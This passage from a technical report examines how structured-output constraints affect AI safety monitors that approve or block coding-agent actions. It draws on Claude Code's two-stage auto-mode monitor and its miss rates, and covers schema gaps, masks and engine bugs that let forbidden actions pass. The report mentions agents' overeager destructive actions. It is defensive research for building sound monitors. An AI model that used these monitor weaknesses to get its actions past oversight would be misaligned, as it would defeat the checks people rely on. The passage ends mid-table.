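The errors also look more like a specific fault than a general loss of judgement. The model almost always got the date, time, attendee and topic right, but went wrong on a number it only had to copy. The test used one small model and one schema, so it cannot show how common such faults are, only that a mask can introduce a serious error that no validity check will catch. A developer can look for such errors by running the same labelled cases with and without the mask and comparing each field, as well as the share of outputs that parse.

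### Reasoning inside the JSON

A schema that contains only an answer field leaves the model no visible space to work out the answer, which probably explains much of the drop in arithmetic accuracy that Ray found. In a smaller test with four models, Ray measured 31.5% accuracy when the prompt asked for JSON without a mask. With a mask, accuracy fell to 26.8% when the schema had only an answer field, but rose to 36.5% when it also had a field for a short rationale.

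Even when the JSON includes a field for reasoning, models can reason worse there than in ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues compared models that reasoned in a JSON field with models that reasoned freely and then wrote only the answer in JSON. In both runs, a mask placed the same limits on the answer.

| Model and task | Reasoning inside the JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, letter puzzle | 2.0% | 71.0% |
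| Qwen3-1.7B, letter puzzle | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, letter puzzle | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, school maths | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, school maths | 91.9% | 93.9% |

The position of the reasoning changed the weaker models' scores by far more than the 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues attributed to the mask on average. Stronger models were much less sensitive to position, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the letter puzzle when it reasoned inside the JSON. The prompts had to describe different formats, so their wording may explain part of the gap.

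Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that a reasoning field can also make answers worse. Their models answered questions by finding a phrase in a passage, a task that needs little reasoning. Adding an explanation field before the answer lowered accuracy in all eleven models, from 63.2% to 36.8% for Phi-3 but only from 72.7% to 70.5% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The researchers suggest that the models could not manage the explanation and the format together. Another possible cause is the task's 64-token output limit. If the same limit applied to the longer format, some explanations would have used up the space for the answer.

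Verma's tests show how large that effect can be. With reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of its tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer field, and its accuracy was 8.4%. A fair comparison of formats therefore needs a limit high enough for both, and a count of the replies that were cut off.

### Model size and training

Model size may not fully explain the difference between Ray's small models and the hosted ones, because the losses do not shrink steadily as models grow. In Ray's tests, a mask lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved with a mask because it followed the format so poorly without one. Its accuracy under the mask also changed when Ray switched from vLLM to another serving program, while the two smaller Qwen models gave similar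 results in both.

Lee and colleagues also found no consistent pattern among larger models. With a mask, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 8.0 points across all formats, only slightly less than Qwen3-8B's 8.7. But the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model lost 2.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Training seems to matter at least as much. Schall and de Melo compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. On the passage questions, a mask lowered the scores of all six instruction-tuned models by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Only two of the five base models improved on this task, although the researchers conclude that base models often benefit. Llama3-8B gained 17.1 points and Mistral-7B gained 6.8, while the other three lost between 17 and 34.

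Schall and de Melo's scoring probably exaggerates the losses. It counted a reply as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it. A free reply could run to 64 tokens, while a JSON answer tends to be shorter and so has fewer chances to include the phrase. They also found that models were less confident in the first word of a masked answer, and they take this as the cause of the losses. However, they looked only at questions that the model got right without a mask and wrong with one, where low confidence is likely whatever the cause.

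The prompt matters too, as dottxt had argued. Schall and de Melo constrained the output to JSON while using a prompt written for ordinary text. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.6%, compared with 71.5% when the prompt described the format. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%. Monitors normally use instruction-tuned models, but a developer who adds a schema without mentioning it in the prompt still takes an unnecessary risk.

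Newer models are not always more robust to format constraints. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a puzzle in which seven people repeatedly swap coloured balls. It scored 98.5% with free-form answers and 85.9% when asked for JSON. The older GPT-4o fell only from 99.2% to 96.5%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was consistently unaffected by the format. This is more consistent with the results on free reasoning than with an explanation based on size or age alone.

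### How far the results apply to monitors

Most of these tests involve maths, logic or finding facts, whereas a monitor reads a policy and a record of events and picks one of a few decisions. A handful of tests are closer to that task, and their results are mostly reassuring about the mask.

Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models whether film reviews were positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words left three of the scores unchanged and raised the fourth from 94.6% to 94.8%. Judging a film review is much easier than judging a command, and the models answered without reasoning. But the task, like a monitor's verdict, is a choice between fixed labels, and the results showed no sign that a mask distorts a simple choice.

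In a second part of the experiment, constraining the output did reduce accuracy, by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". A monitor could lose accuracy in the same way if its policy refers to "violations" and "safe" actions while its schema accepts only "deny" and "allow". Using the same words in the policy, the prompt and the schema avoids the problem.

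Schall and de Melo used multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test. Seven of their eleven models changed by less than two points, but Llama3-8B-Instruct lost 13.4 and Phi-3 lost 12.0. They only simulated the constraint, by placing the opening of a JSON object before the answer and comparing the probabilities of the options, so any loss must have come from the JSON context and not from a mask. The two large drops suggest that the format can worsen a model's answers even when it only has to choose from a short list.

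The tasks nearest to monitoring come from Yuan and colleagues. GPT-4o judged whether statements that other language models had made while assessing loan applications contained a factual error or, in a separate task, a causal one. It was right on 69.3% of the factual judgements and 48.4% of the causal ones when it answered freely, and on 70.0% and 49.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. Asking for JSON therefore did not noticeably harm the factual judgements. The causal result is weak evidence, because GPT-4o did no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Neither result measures the effect of a mask, since the JSON was only requested in the prompt.

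*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared how larger hosted models extracted values from 115 audio-based records with and without enforcement by the provider, using the same prompt.

| Model | Correct values, schema in prompt only | Correct values, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% |

None of the differences is large for a test of this size. Enforcement barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which was the preferred reviewer in early versions of Codex. Oddly, the share of its outputs that passed the benchmark's JSON check fell from 86.9% to 80.8% with enforcement, so a developer would still need to validate them. The task was so hard that most values were wrong with or without enforcement, which makes it a weak test of whether a mask causes errors in judgements that the model would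 otherwise get right.

Research on model judges has mostly measured formatting. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON verdict in their replies, but only a few consistently returned only JSON. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs, recommends enforcing a schema because replies that reached the token limit caused parsing errors. Neither paper compares the accuracy of verdicts with and without a mask. A limited search found no study that makes this comparison for safety monitors, and none that tests the effect on the most capable models of late 2026.

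On the available evidence, a JSON mask probably changes few verdicts from a capable hosted model that reasons before it answers. A small open model that must answer immediately could lose a lot of accuracy, and much of that loss might remain if the developer removed the mask but still asked for JSON. Accuracy alone cannot show whether more forbidden actions would run, because it counts a needless denial and a mistaken approval as equally bad.

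### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would give the same monitor the same labelled actions in three ways:

| Run | The prompt asks for | Mask | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prose that ends with a decision | Off | The baseline |
| B | The running schema | Off | B against A gives the cost of the request |
| C | The running schema | On | C against B gives the cost of the mask |

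The policy, event record, field order and output limit would stay the same wherever the formats allow. The researchers would repeat all three runs with the model's hidden reasoning on and off, using at least one small open model and one leading hosted model. They would also run B twice, because if two identical runs differ on 3% of actions, a similar difference between B and C is not evidence that the mask had an effect.

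The researchers would report, separately for forbidden and harmless actions, how many the monitor approved, how many it denied or escalated, and how many received an unusable verdict. People could read the replies that the parser rejected in runs A and B, so that a missing quotation mark did not count as bad judgement. The researchers would also check what verdict run C gave to each forbidden action that had an unusable verdict in run B. A fail-closed gate blocks all of these actions in run B, so any that receives a valid "allow" in run C is a forbidden action that the mask let through.

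The test would need many more forbidden actions than the 52 real incidents in Anthropic's set, where one changed verdict moves the result by 1.9 percentage points. That is larger than the average loss from a mask in the study by Lee and colleagues. If a mask raises the share of forbidden actions approved by 1.6 points, and runs B and C disagree on 5% of forbidden actions, the researchers would need about 1,500 such actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Synthetic cases could supply that number, with real incidents as a separate check.

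If the monitor approved more forbidden actions in run C than in run B, the developer would have a reason to remove the mask or apply it later in the reply. If B and C gave the same results but A gave better ones, removing the mask would not help, and the developer would need to change the instructions in the prompt.

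## Letting the monitor reason before its verdict is fixed

A monitor can reason about a case before deciding and still return its verdict in a fixed format. The reasoning can go in an early field of the JSON, in a separate call, in hidden thinking, or in ordinary prose before the JSON begins. The decoding mask covers a different part of the output in each design.

| Design | What the monitor writes about the branch deletion | Where the mask applies |
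|---|---|---|
| Rationale field first | One JSON object, with the rationale before the decision | The whole reply |
| Two calls | A judgement in prose, which a second call turns into JSON | The second call |
| Hidden thinking | Reasoning that the gate never sees, then the JSON | The JSON |
| Trigger | Prose, then the JSON in the same reply | From the start of the JSON |

All four add tokens, which delays the verdict. Developers who need a faster verdict can instead drop the JSON and read the decision from a single token.

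### What a model loses by answering at once

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a grammar that permits only the answer leaves it little room to work the answer out. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for grammars that accept only a finite set of answers. Under such a grammar, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC0, which are those that a certain kind of circuit can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is.

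Deciding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another is probably outside TC0. If it is, as most complexity theorists believe, no such model can solve this problem in one token for inputs of every size. A suitable model can solve it with enough reasoning tokens, because each token can carry out one more step of the search. A monitor faces a similar problem when a command runs a script that calls other scripts, and it has to find out whether any of them deletes the branch.

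The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't predict how often a real monitor will misjudge a short command. It also doesn't cover the running schema, because the rationale there can be any length. When a model reasons worse in a JSON field than in prose, the cause must be something else, such as its training or the wording of the prompt.

### A rationale field before the decision

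The running schema already uses the design that needs the least compute, in which the model must write a rationale before it chooses a decision. The rationale in the example verdict takes about 20 tokens.

Wahi measured how the order of score and rationale affected a model that rated 54 codebases from 1 to 5. In the first five rounds, the schema put the score before the rationale, and Wahi tried to improve the ratings by rewriting the model's scoring guide. In the sixth, Wahi kept the guide unchanged and put the rationale first.

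| Round | Change | Ratings that matched the reference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original guide | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 0.57 |

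Wahi's explanation is that the order of a model's output constrains it even when it ignores an instruction. The failure of round 4 fits this explanation, since a model that has already written its score cannot use the verification to choose that score.

The evidence is thin, however. Reversing the order raised the number of matches by five over the previous round but by only three over the original guide. Even if it corrected five ratings and made none worse, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Engineers had scored only 15 of the codebases, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so much of the gain is closer agreement with another model. Still, the change is worth adopting on modest evidence because it has almost no downside.

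A rationale field doesn't remove all of the accuracy loss caused by structured output formats. The formats that Lee and colleagues tested already put the reasoning before the answer, and the open models still lost accuracy. This order also makes truncation more harmful, because a monitor that reaches its token limit during a long rationale never writes a decision.

### A second call that only formats

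In the two-call approach, the first prompt doesn't mention JSON. The monitor reads the policy and the command and answers in prose, perhaps concluding that the user may have meant only local branches. In the second call, a model puts that judgement into the running schema, with the token mask on.

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, adding the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 percentage points. With the second call, formatted answers were as accurate as free-form ones for most combinations of model and task. The main exception was Nemotron 3 Nano on science questions, where formatted answers remained 7 points less accurate.

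The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds another request that can fail. If each call independently fails 1% of the time, about 2% of actions get no verdict.

The formatter can also change the decision. Qwen3-8B's formatted answers to the science questions were 7 points more accurate than its free answers, although faithful copying would not make an answer more correct. The scoring program may have missed some correct answers in the free prose, but the formatting call also received the original task, so the model may have reconsidered some of its answers. If a monitor's formatter can revise a judgement in this way, it can also change "deny" to "allow".

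Sometimes the formatter loses the answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers from other models' prose. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Llama3-8B scored 12.0% and Gemma2-9B scored 22.9% with this method. When each model wrote its own final answer under a mask, the scores were 30.0% and 50.1%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to Claude 3 Haiku failing to capture the answers.

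Vague prose makes such errors more likely. If the monitor writes "I would be reluctant to run this without asking the user", the formatter has to choose between "deny" and "escalate", and an unreliable one might output "allow" with a medium risk. A developer can require the prose to end with one of the three decisions and have code compare that word with the JSON. If the two differ, the gate can treat the verdict as unusable. Withholding the command and the policy from the formatter also leaves it less information for judging the case again.

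### Hidden thinking, then a constrained answer

Many recent models can produce a hidden chain of reasoning before their visible reply. The mask applies only to the JSON, so the monitor can reason freely and give its structured verdict in one call instead of two.

Lee and colleagues found that turning thinking on significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points. Some of that gain is unrelated to format, because thinking can improve free answers too. Comparing free and formatted answers with thinking on for both is more informative. In that comparison, formatted answers ranged from 3 points worse to 8 points better than free answers across the six open models and three reasoning tasks, so the format tax had nearly disappeared.

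The prompt still asked for a format, but this hardly affected the thinking. At most about 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format, and the models thought for longer on harder questions whether or not they had to format the answer.

Thinking is less predictable than a second call. It made results significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons, eight of them on logic puzzles. It can also use far more tokens than the answer does. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens of thinking for an answer that might need only a few dozen. A monitor that reaches its token limit while thinking returns no verdict, so the developer has to set the limit and the gate's deadline together.

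### Switching the constraint on partway through

A model can also reason in visible prose and then write the JSON in the same reply. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as extending the grammar so that every output consists of reasoning followed by a valid answer:

```
reply ::= reasoning verdict
```

The CRANE paper proves that suitably extending an answer-only grammar to allow reasoning before the answer restores the problem-solving ability that the original grammar removes. Its method alternates between free and constrained generation. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle. When its output was constrained throughout, it wrote a valid formula that gave the wrong price. When it generated freely throughout, its formula contained a syntax error. CRANE let it reason freely and then constrained only the formula, which was valid and correct. On tests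 of symbolic maths and logic, CRANE improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both ordinary constrained decoding and free generation.

CRANE switches the mask on and off when the model writes particular delimiters. Nguyen and colleagues object that this requires carefully prepared examples in the prompt and extra code to extract the answer. Their own method, In-Writing, switches only once. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace, and the mask then stays on until the answer is complete. For the branch deletion, the reply might be:

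```
The user asked to clean up old branches but did not mention the server.
Deleting shared branches is permanent.
{"rationale": "The request may cover only local branches.",
 "risk": "high", "decision": "deny"}
```

In-Writing beat a separate formatter in 13 of 14 comparisons, although some of the margins were tiny. Its largest reported gain, 27 points, comes from the medical task on which the formatter lost answers, so it reflects that formatter's failures more than the benefits of free reasoning. In-Writing adds only 10 to 20 tokens to a free answer, which took between half a second and a second and a half in these tests. But the developer has to control the decoding software, so the method mainly suits those who run their own models.

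The trigger can come too early. When the prompt showed Qwen3-8B the required JSON and one worked example, the model scored 86.0% on school maths, compared with 89.5% when the prompt did not mention JSON. The model sometimes wrote a brace before it had finished the calculation, and the mask then forced it to answer. Monitors are especially exposed to this because shell commands often contain braces. A monitor that quotes `git push origin --delete old-{login,search}` in its reasoning could switch the mask on in the middle of the command. The rationale field in the running schema would still give it some space to finish reasoning, but a schema with only a decision field would not.

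Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only the end-of-reply token as the trigger. The model then finishes its prose, and the mask makes it add the JSON instead of stopping. But a model that repeats itself endlessly never produces that token, so they also propose a limit on the free text, after which the mask switches on. This guarantees a valid answer, which is useful in a maths test, but in a monitor it would produce a decision from unfinished reasoning and hide the fault. A fail-closed gate is safer if it treats a reply that reaches the limit as unusable.

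### Reading the verdict from one token

If a monitor only needs to return one of a few labels, the software can choose the label without generating any text. It runs the model once over the prompt to get a score for every possible next token, then compares the labels' scores. The label with the highest score is also the most probable, because converting the scores to probabilities keeps them in the same order.

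In the running example, software that samples from the probabilities approves the deletion about one time in seven. Software that always takes the most probable verdict, here "deny", would block it every time. The developer can also set a threshold, such as running a command only if "allow" has a probability above 0.9. That probability may not match how often the monitor is right, so the developer has to choose the threshold using labelled cases.

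The software has to read the probabilities at the position where the monitor writes its verdict. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. One of them writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the probabilities at the first position instead, they measured a block rate of zero for this model, which in fact blocks almost everything.

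Invented numbers can show how this happens:

| Position | Line break | "safe" | "unsafe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9998 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | Allow |
| After two line breaks | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Block |

At the first position, the model is almost certain to write a line break. The probabilities of the two labels there are tiny and don't indicate the model's verdict, but one is still larger, so the software can mistake that label for the verdict. A space can cause a similar error, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

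Zhang and colleagues now report the total probability of the two labels for every run, and treat a total well below 1 as a formatting fault. A gate can apply the same check to each action:

```
total = p("allow") + p("deny") + p("escalate")

if total < 0.95:
    block(command)         # unusable verdict
elif p("allow") / total > 0.9:
    run(command)
else:
    block(command)
```

Constrained decoding can hide the same fault. If the mask permits only the labels at the first position, the software rescales their tiny probabilities to sum to 1 and returns a label that looks normal. The total in the code above equals Z, the combined probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, so a developer who uses a mask can detect the fault by logging Z and checking for very low values.

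A single-token verdict is fast and cannot be malformed, but it leaves no room for visible reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues' theorem applies fully to this design.

### Claude Code's two-stage monitor

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), checks actions in up to two stages. In the first stage, the monitor answers with one token, yes to block the action or no to allow it, without reasoning and under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, a second stage examines the same action and reasons step by step before deciding.

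The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the servers can reuse nearly all of the first prompt's computation when they process the second. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic pays for reasoning only on the few that look dangerous.

The monitor first checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then looks for exceptions, and finally considers what the user authorised. In the branch example, the first stage would ideally return yes because deleting branches on a server is destructive. The second stage would then check whether "clean up old branches" covers them, and confirm the block because the user did not name them.

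Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two stages differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them does not show whether reasoning itself makes the monitor more lenient. The second stage sees only actions that the first has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. Even a second stage that decided by coin toss would halve the false blocks and let more dangerous actions through. The instructions also differ, since the first stage is told to lean towards blocking and the second to reason carefully. A fair test would give every action to both versions, with the same instruction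 about caution, and let the reasoning version block actions that the quick one had allowed.

The second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but only about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the attempted thefts. It can therefore tell harmless actions from the other two kinds fairly well. If one in 200 reviewed actions is forbidden and the measured rates hold, then for every 10,000 reviewed actions the second stage would prevent about 800 needless blocks and let about five more forbidden actions run.

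Reasoning can also lead the monitor to excuse an action it should flag, which may explain some of the mistakes about consent mentioned earlier. For example, if a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), the monitor may treat that as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to correct such mistakes by changing the prompt but found no version that did more good than harm. Wahi's rewrites of the scoring guide similarly brought no improvement.

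The monitor's input also affects its accuracy. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to the transcript, the monitor did worse on the overeager cases. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and kept only the agent's actions, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026, the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the monitor with synthetic attacks. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings.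 Neither study reports separate results for the two stages, so neither shows how much the reasoning contributes.

### When auto mode gets no readable answer

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed, blocking the action if the monitor's response doesn't parse. Anthropic confirms this in its current documentation, which includes the error message "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

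The block is easy to overlook because Claude Code doesn't show its usual notification or add the action to the list of recent blocks. In an interactive session, the user may see only a dim line under the command. Anthropic says retrying the action usually works.

According to finisky's blog post about the code, *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an unreadable answer in the first stage sends the action to the second, and an unreadable answer in the second blocks it. Anthropic's documentation does not make this distinction. The post also gives output limits of 64 tokens for the first stage and 4,096 for the second. If the post is right, a monitor that reasons past the second limit without reaching a decision also blocks the action.

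If the conversation in an interactive session is too long for the monitor to read, Claude Code asks the user to decide. After the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. If Anthropic's servers perform the review and return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row.

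Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action, but it tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and does not count the block towards the limits. Older versions counted it and gave the agent the same message as for a real denial. Retrying triggers the filter again because the conversation is the same, so the user has to approve the action in another mode or start a new conversation.

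## What gets past a valid schema

A forbidden action can run even when the monitor's output satisfies the schema, or when the software wrongly reports that it does. Unlike an unreadable answer, these failures give the gate no error to act on. The fault may be in the schema, the engine that enforces it, the parser, or the code that passes the verdict to the gate.

### Gaps in the schema

The running schema lists `decision` under `required`. If a developer leaves it off that list, this output is valid:

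```json
{"rationale": "The user asked for a clean-up.", "risk": "low"}
```

A gate that runs commands only on "allow" would block a command whose decision is missing. But many programs load JSON into a typed object and fill any missing field with a default. Lijin's receipt schema, for example, gave the quantity field a default of 1. If a monitor's code gave `decision` a default of "allow", a missing decision would become an approval after the output had passed validation.

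Typos can also loosen a schema, because validators following the JSON Schema standard ordinarily ignore keywords they do not recognise. If a developer types `enmu` instead of `enum`, the decision field accepts any text. Typing `require` instead of `required` makes every field optional. A misspelled value is easier to notice. According to Miggo's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg*, a schema with the type "stsring" caused an error that the model server vLLM did not handle, which let a user disrupt the service.

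Even a correctly spelled keyword may do nothing. The `format` keyword describes text such as dates and email addresses, but *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that validators ignore it by default under the current standard. If a verdict includes an expiry time so that an approval lasts only ten minutes, a validator with default settings would accept "never" in that field.

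Developers can find gaps in a schema by giving the validator outputs it should reject, such as one without a decision, one with the decision "maybe" and one with an extra field. If any of these passes, the schema is looser than they intended.

### A schema with no way to abstain

Suppose the prompt tells the monitor to escalate unclear cases, but the schema lists only "allow" and "deny". On the branch deletion, the model gives "escalate" a probability of 0.45, "allow" 0.30 and "deny" 0.25. The mask removes "escalate" and rescales the other two:

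```
P(allow) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.545
P(deny)  = 0.25 / (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.455
```

With the mask, the monitor approves the deletion about 55% of the time, although its most likely answer was to ask a person. Without the mask, it would write "escalate" 45% of the time, the validator would reject the word, and a fail-closed gate would block the command.

| How the software picks the decision | No mask, fail-closed gate | Mask without "escalate" |
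|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion to the probabilities | The deletion runs 30% of the time | It runs 55% of the time |
| Always takes the most probable word | It never runs | It always runs |

The second row is more alarming because many developers set the temperature to zero to make a monitor consistent. Here, that setting would turn a monitor that always escalates into one that always approves. A developer who logs the combined probability of the permitted words, 0.55, would see the problem. Deleting "escalate" from the prompt as well would hide this warning without making the model more certain of the answer.

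Number fields can force a choice in a similar way. Lijin describes a field that accepts only whole numbers. A model that would otherwise write 51.7 has to stop at 51, although 52 is closer, because the mask blocks the decimal point after the model has written 51. If a gate blocks actions with risk scores above 80, a monitor that would otherwise write 80.7 would write 80, and the action would run.

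OpenAI warns in its guide to structured outputs that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may make up values to do so. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The running schema does not allow an empty decision, so this monitor's prompt should tell the model to return "escalate" when the command is empty, corrupted or irrelevant.

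OpenAI and Anthropic let a refusal override the schema, so the gate receives an unusable verdict. If a developer runs an open model with a token mask, they have to build this exception themselves. Without it, a model that would have written "I can't help with this request" has to produce a risk level and a decision. The refusal may still appear in the rationale, but the gate doesn't check that field. A schema can also make a model less likely to refuse, so only the monitor's developer should be able to set the schema.

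### Verdicts that mean the opposite

A model can reach the right conclusion and record the opposite. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested model judges on criteria for medical conversations. A reply meets one criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave the judges a made-up reply that only asked for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned `"criteria_met": true`, then explained that the reply did ask a question and should fail. It had apparently taken "true" to mean the fault was present. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, but it returned only a score, so Han and Kim could not tell whether it had made the same mistake.

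This was one invented test item, so it gives no error rate, but the cause is easy to reproduce in a monitor. With a field named `no_violation`, the model has to write "true" when it finds nothing, which is easy to get wrong. "Allow" and "deny" are less confusing because they name what the gate will do. A developer who keeps the rationale can also read a sample of approvals and look for rationales that contradict them.

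### Features the engine does not enforce

Few engines can translate every feature of JSON Schema into a grammar. If an engine does not support a feature, it can reject the schema, which the developer will notice, or ignore the feature and generate output anyway. Geng and colleagues call an engine that ignores the feature under-constrained, because it permits output that the schema forbids.

One study tested six engines on nearly 10,000 schemas from real projects. For each engine, it measured the share of schemas the engine accepted and, among those, the share whose output passed an independent validator. The table shows the results for simple function calls and for the hardest schemas tested, which have 100 to 500 fields.

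| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Valid output, if accepted | Hard schemas: accepted | Valid output, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI accepted very few of the hard schemas but enforced every one it accepted. Not all of the failures in the other rows were silent. Outlines scored badly mainly because it timed out, which a gate would detect. The open engines used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so their results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

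Geng and colleagues also tested the engines without a model. They stepped each engine, one token at a time, through valid and invalid objects from the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups its cases into 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, compared with eight for Outlines, seven for llama.cpp and one for Guidance. XGrammar accepted almost all the schemas but left parts of them unenforced. It failed to compile schemas in only three categories, while the others failed in 25 to 42.

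These results are for software from late 2024. Even then, a small verdict carried little risk, because all four open engines listed support for the three main features of the running schema: required fields, fixed lists of values and a ban on extra fields. The risk grows when a developer adds a more elaborate rule. For instance, the policy never lets a critical-risk action run, and JSON Schema can express this as a condition:

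```json
"if":   {"properties": {"risk": {"const": "critical"}}},
"then": {"properties": {"decision": {"enum": ["deny", "escalate"]}}}
```

According to a checklist by Geng and colleagues, none of the six engines supported `if`. An engine that skipped an `if` rule against combining "critical" with "allow" would let the monitor write both, and the developer might believe the mask had prevented it. All six supported `anyOf`, which lists alternative versions of an object, so the developer could write one version for critical risk and another for the lower levels. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output would also catch the forbidden pair.

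Newer tests of simple grammars are more reassuring. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) gave XGrammar lists of permitted names, much like a monitor's list of decisions, including awkward cases such as quotation marks and very long names. XGrammar accepted all 90 permitted strings and rejected all 772 others. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared several engines on programming languages and JSON, and most handled more than 99% of the samples correctly.

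Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved an engine correct. They checked GreatGramma, a published method, in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They showed that after any valid beginning, the engine permits exactly those tokens that can still lead to a valid output. They also found a bug in the published design that could let the model stop in the middle of an element. A monitor might then end its reply at `"decision":"den`. A JSON parser would catch this because the closing quotation mark and brace are missing.

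The proof assumes that white space between elements doesn't change their meaning, which is true of JSON but not of every format. It covers only the step from grammar to mask, so a developer can still write the wrong grammar or run a server that never calls the engine.

### When the service rejects the schema

Large schemas still cause problems with hosted services, but the failures are usually easy to see. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models extract data from CVs. With the schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 outputs were valid. With the structured-output features of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three services rejected the schema and returned nothing. *DConstrain* (2026) reports that an engine for diffusion models failed on 1,072 schemas, 18.6% of the paper's test set. (A diffusion model refines a whole text in several passes instead of writing from left to right.) The most common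 cause was an unsupported keyword or combination of keywords.

A rejected schema becomes dangerous if the client then retries the call without it. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) used a fallback for calls that a provider would not complete with the schema attached, though rate limits and content-policy errors could also trigger it. The paper counted 245 genuine schema rejections, including 132 over size or compilation limits and 89 over ways of allowing extra fields. An earlier report of the same run had put the rejection rate at 62%, apparently because it included calls that had only hit a rate limit.

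If a monitor falls back to unconstrained output whenever the provider is busy, the developer would see that a verdict had arrived but not that the constraint had been dropped. The fallback should either validate the unconstrained output against the same schema or return no verdict.

### Serving paths on which the constraint is off

Han and Kim found a case in which Google's batch service, which processes large jobs, accepted a schema but did not apply it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept failing their format check, and so did the model they replaced it with. They then ran a controlled test in which the prompt asked for output that contradicted the schema. If the constraint was on, the output would match the schema anyway.

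| Google setting for the schema | Ordinary requests | Batch requests |
|---|---|---|
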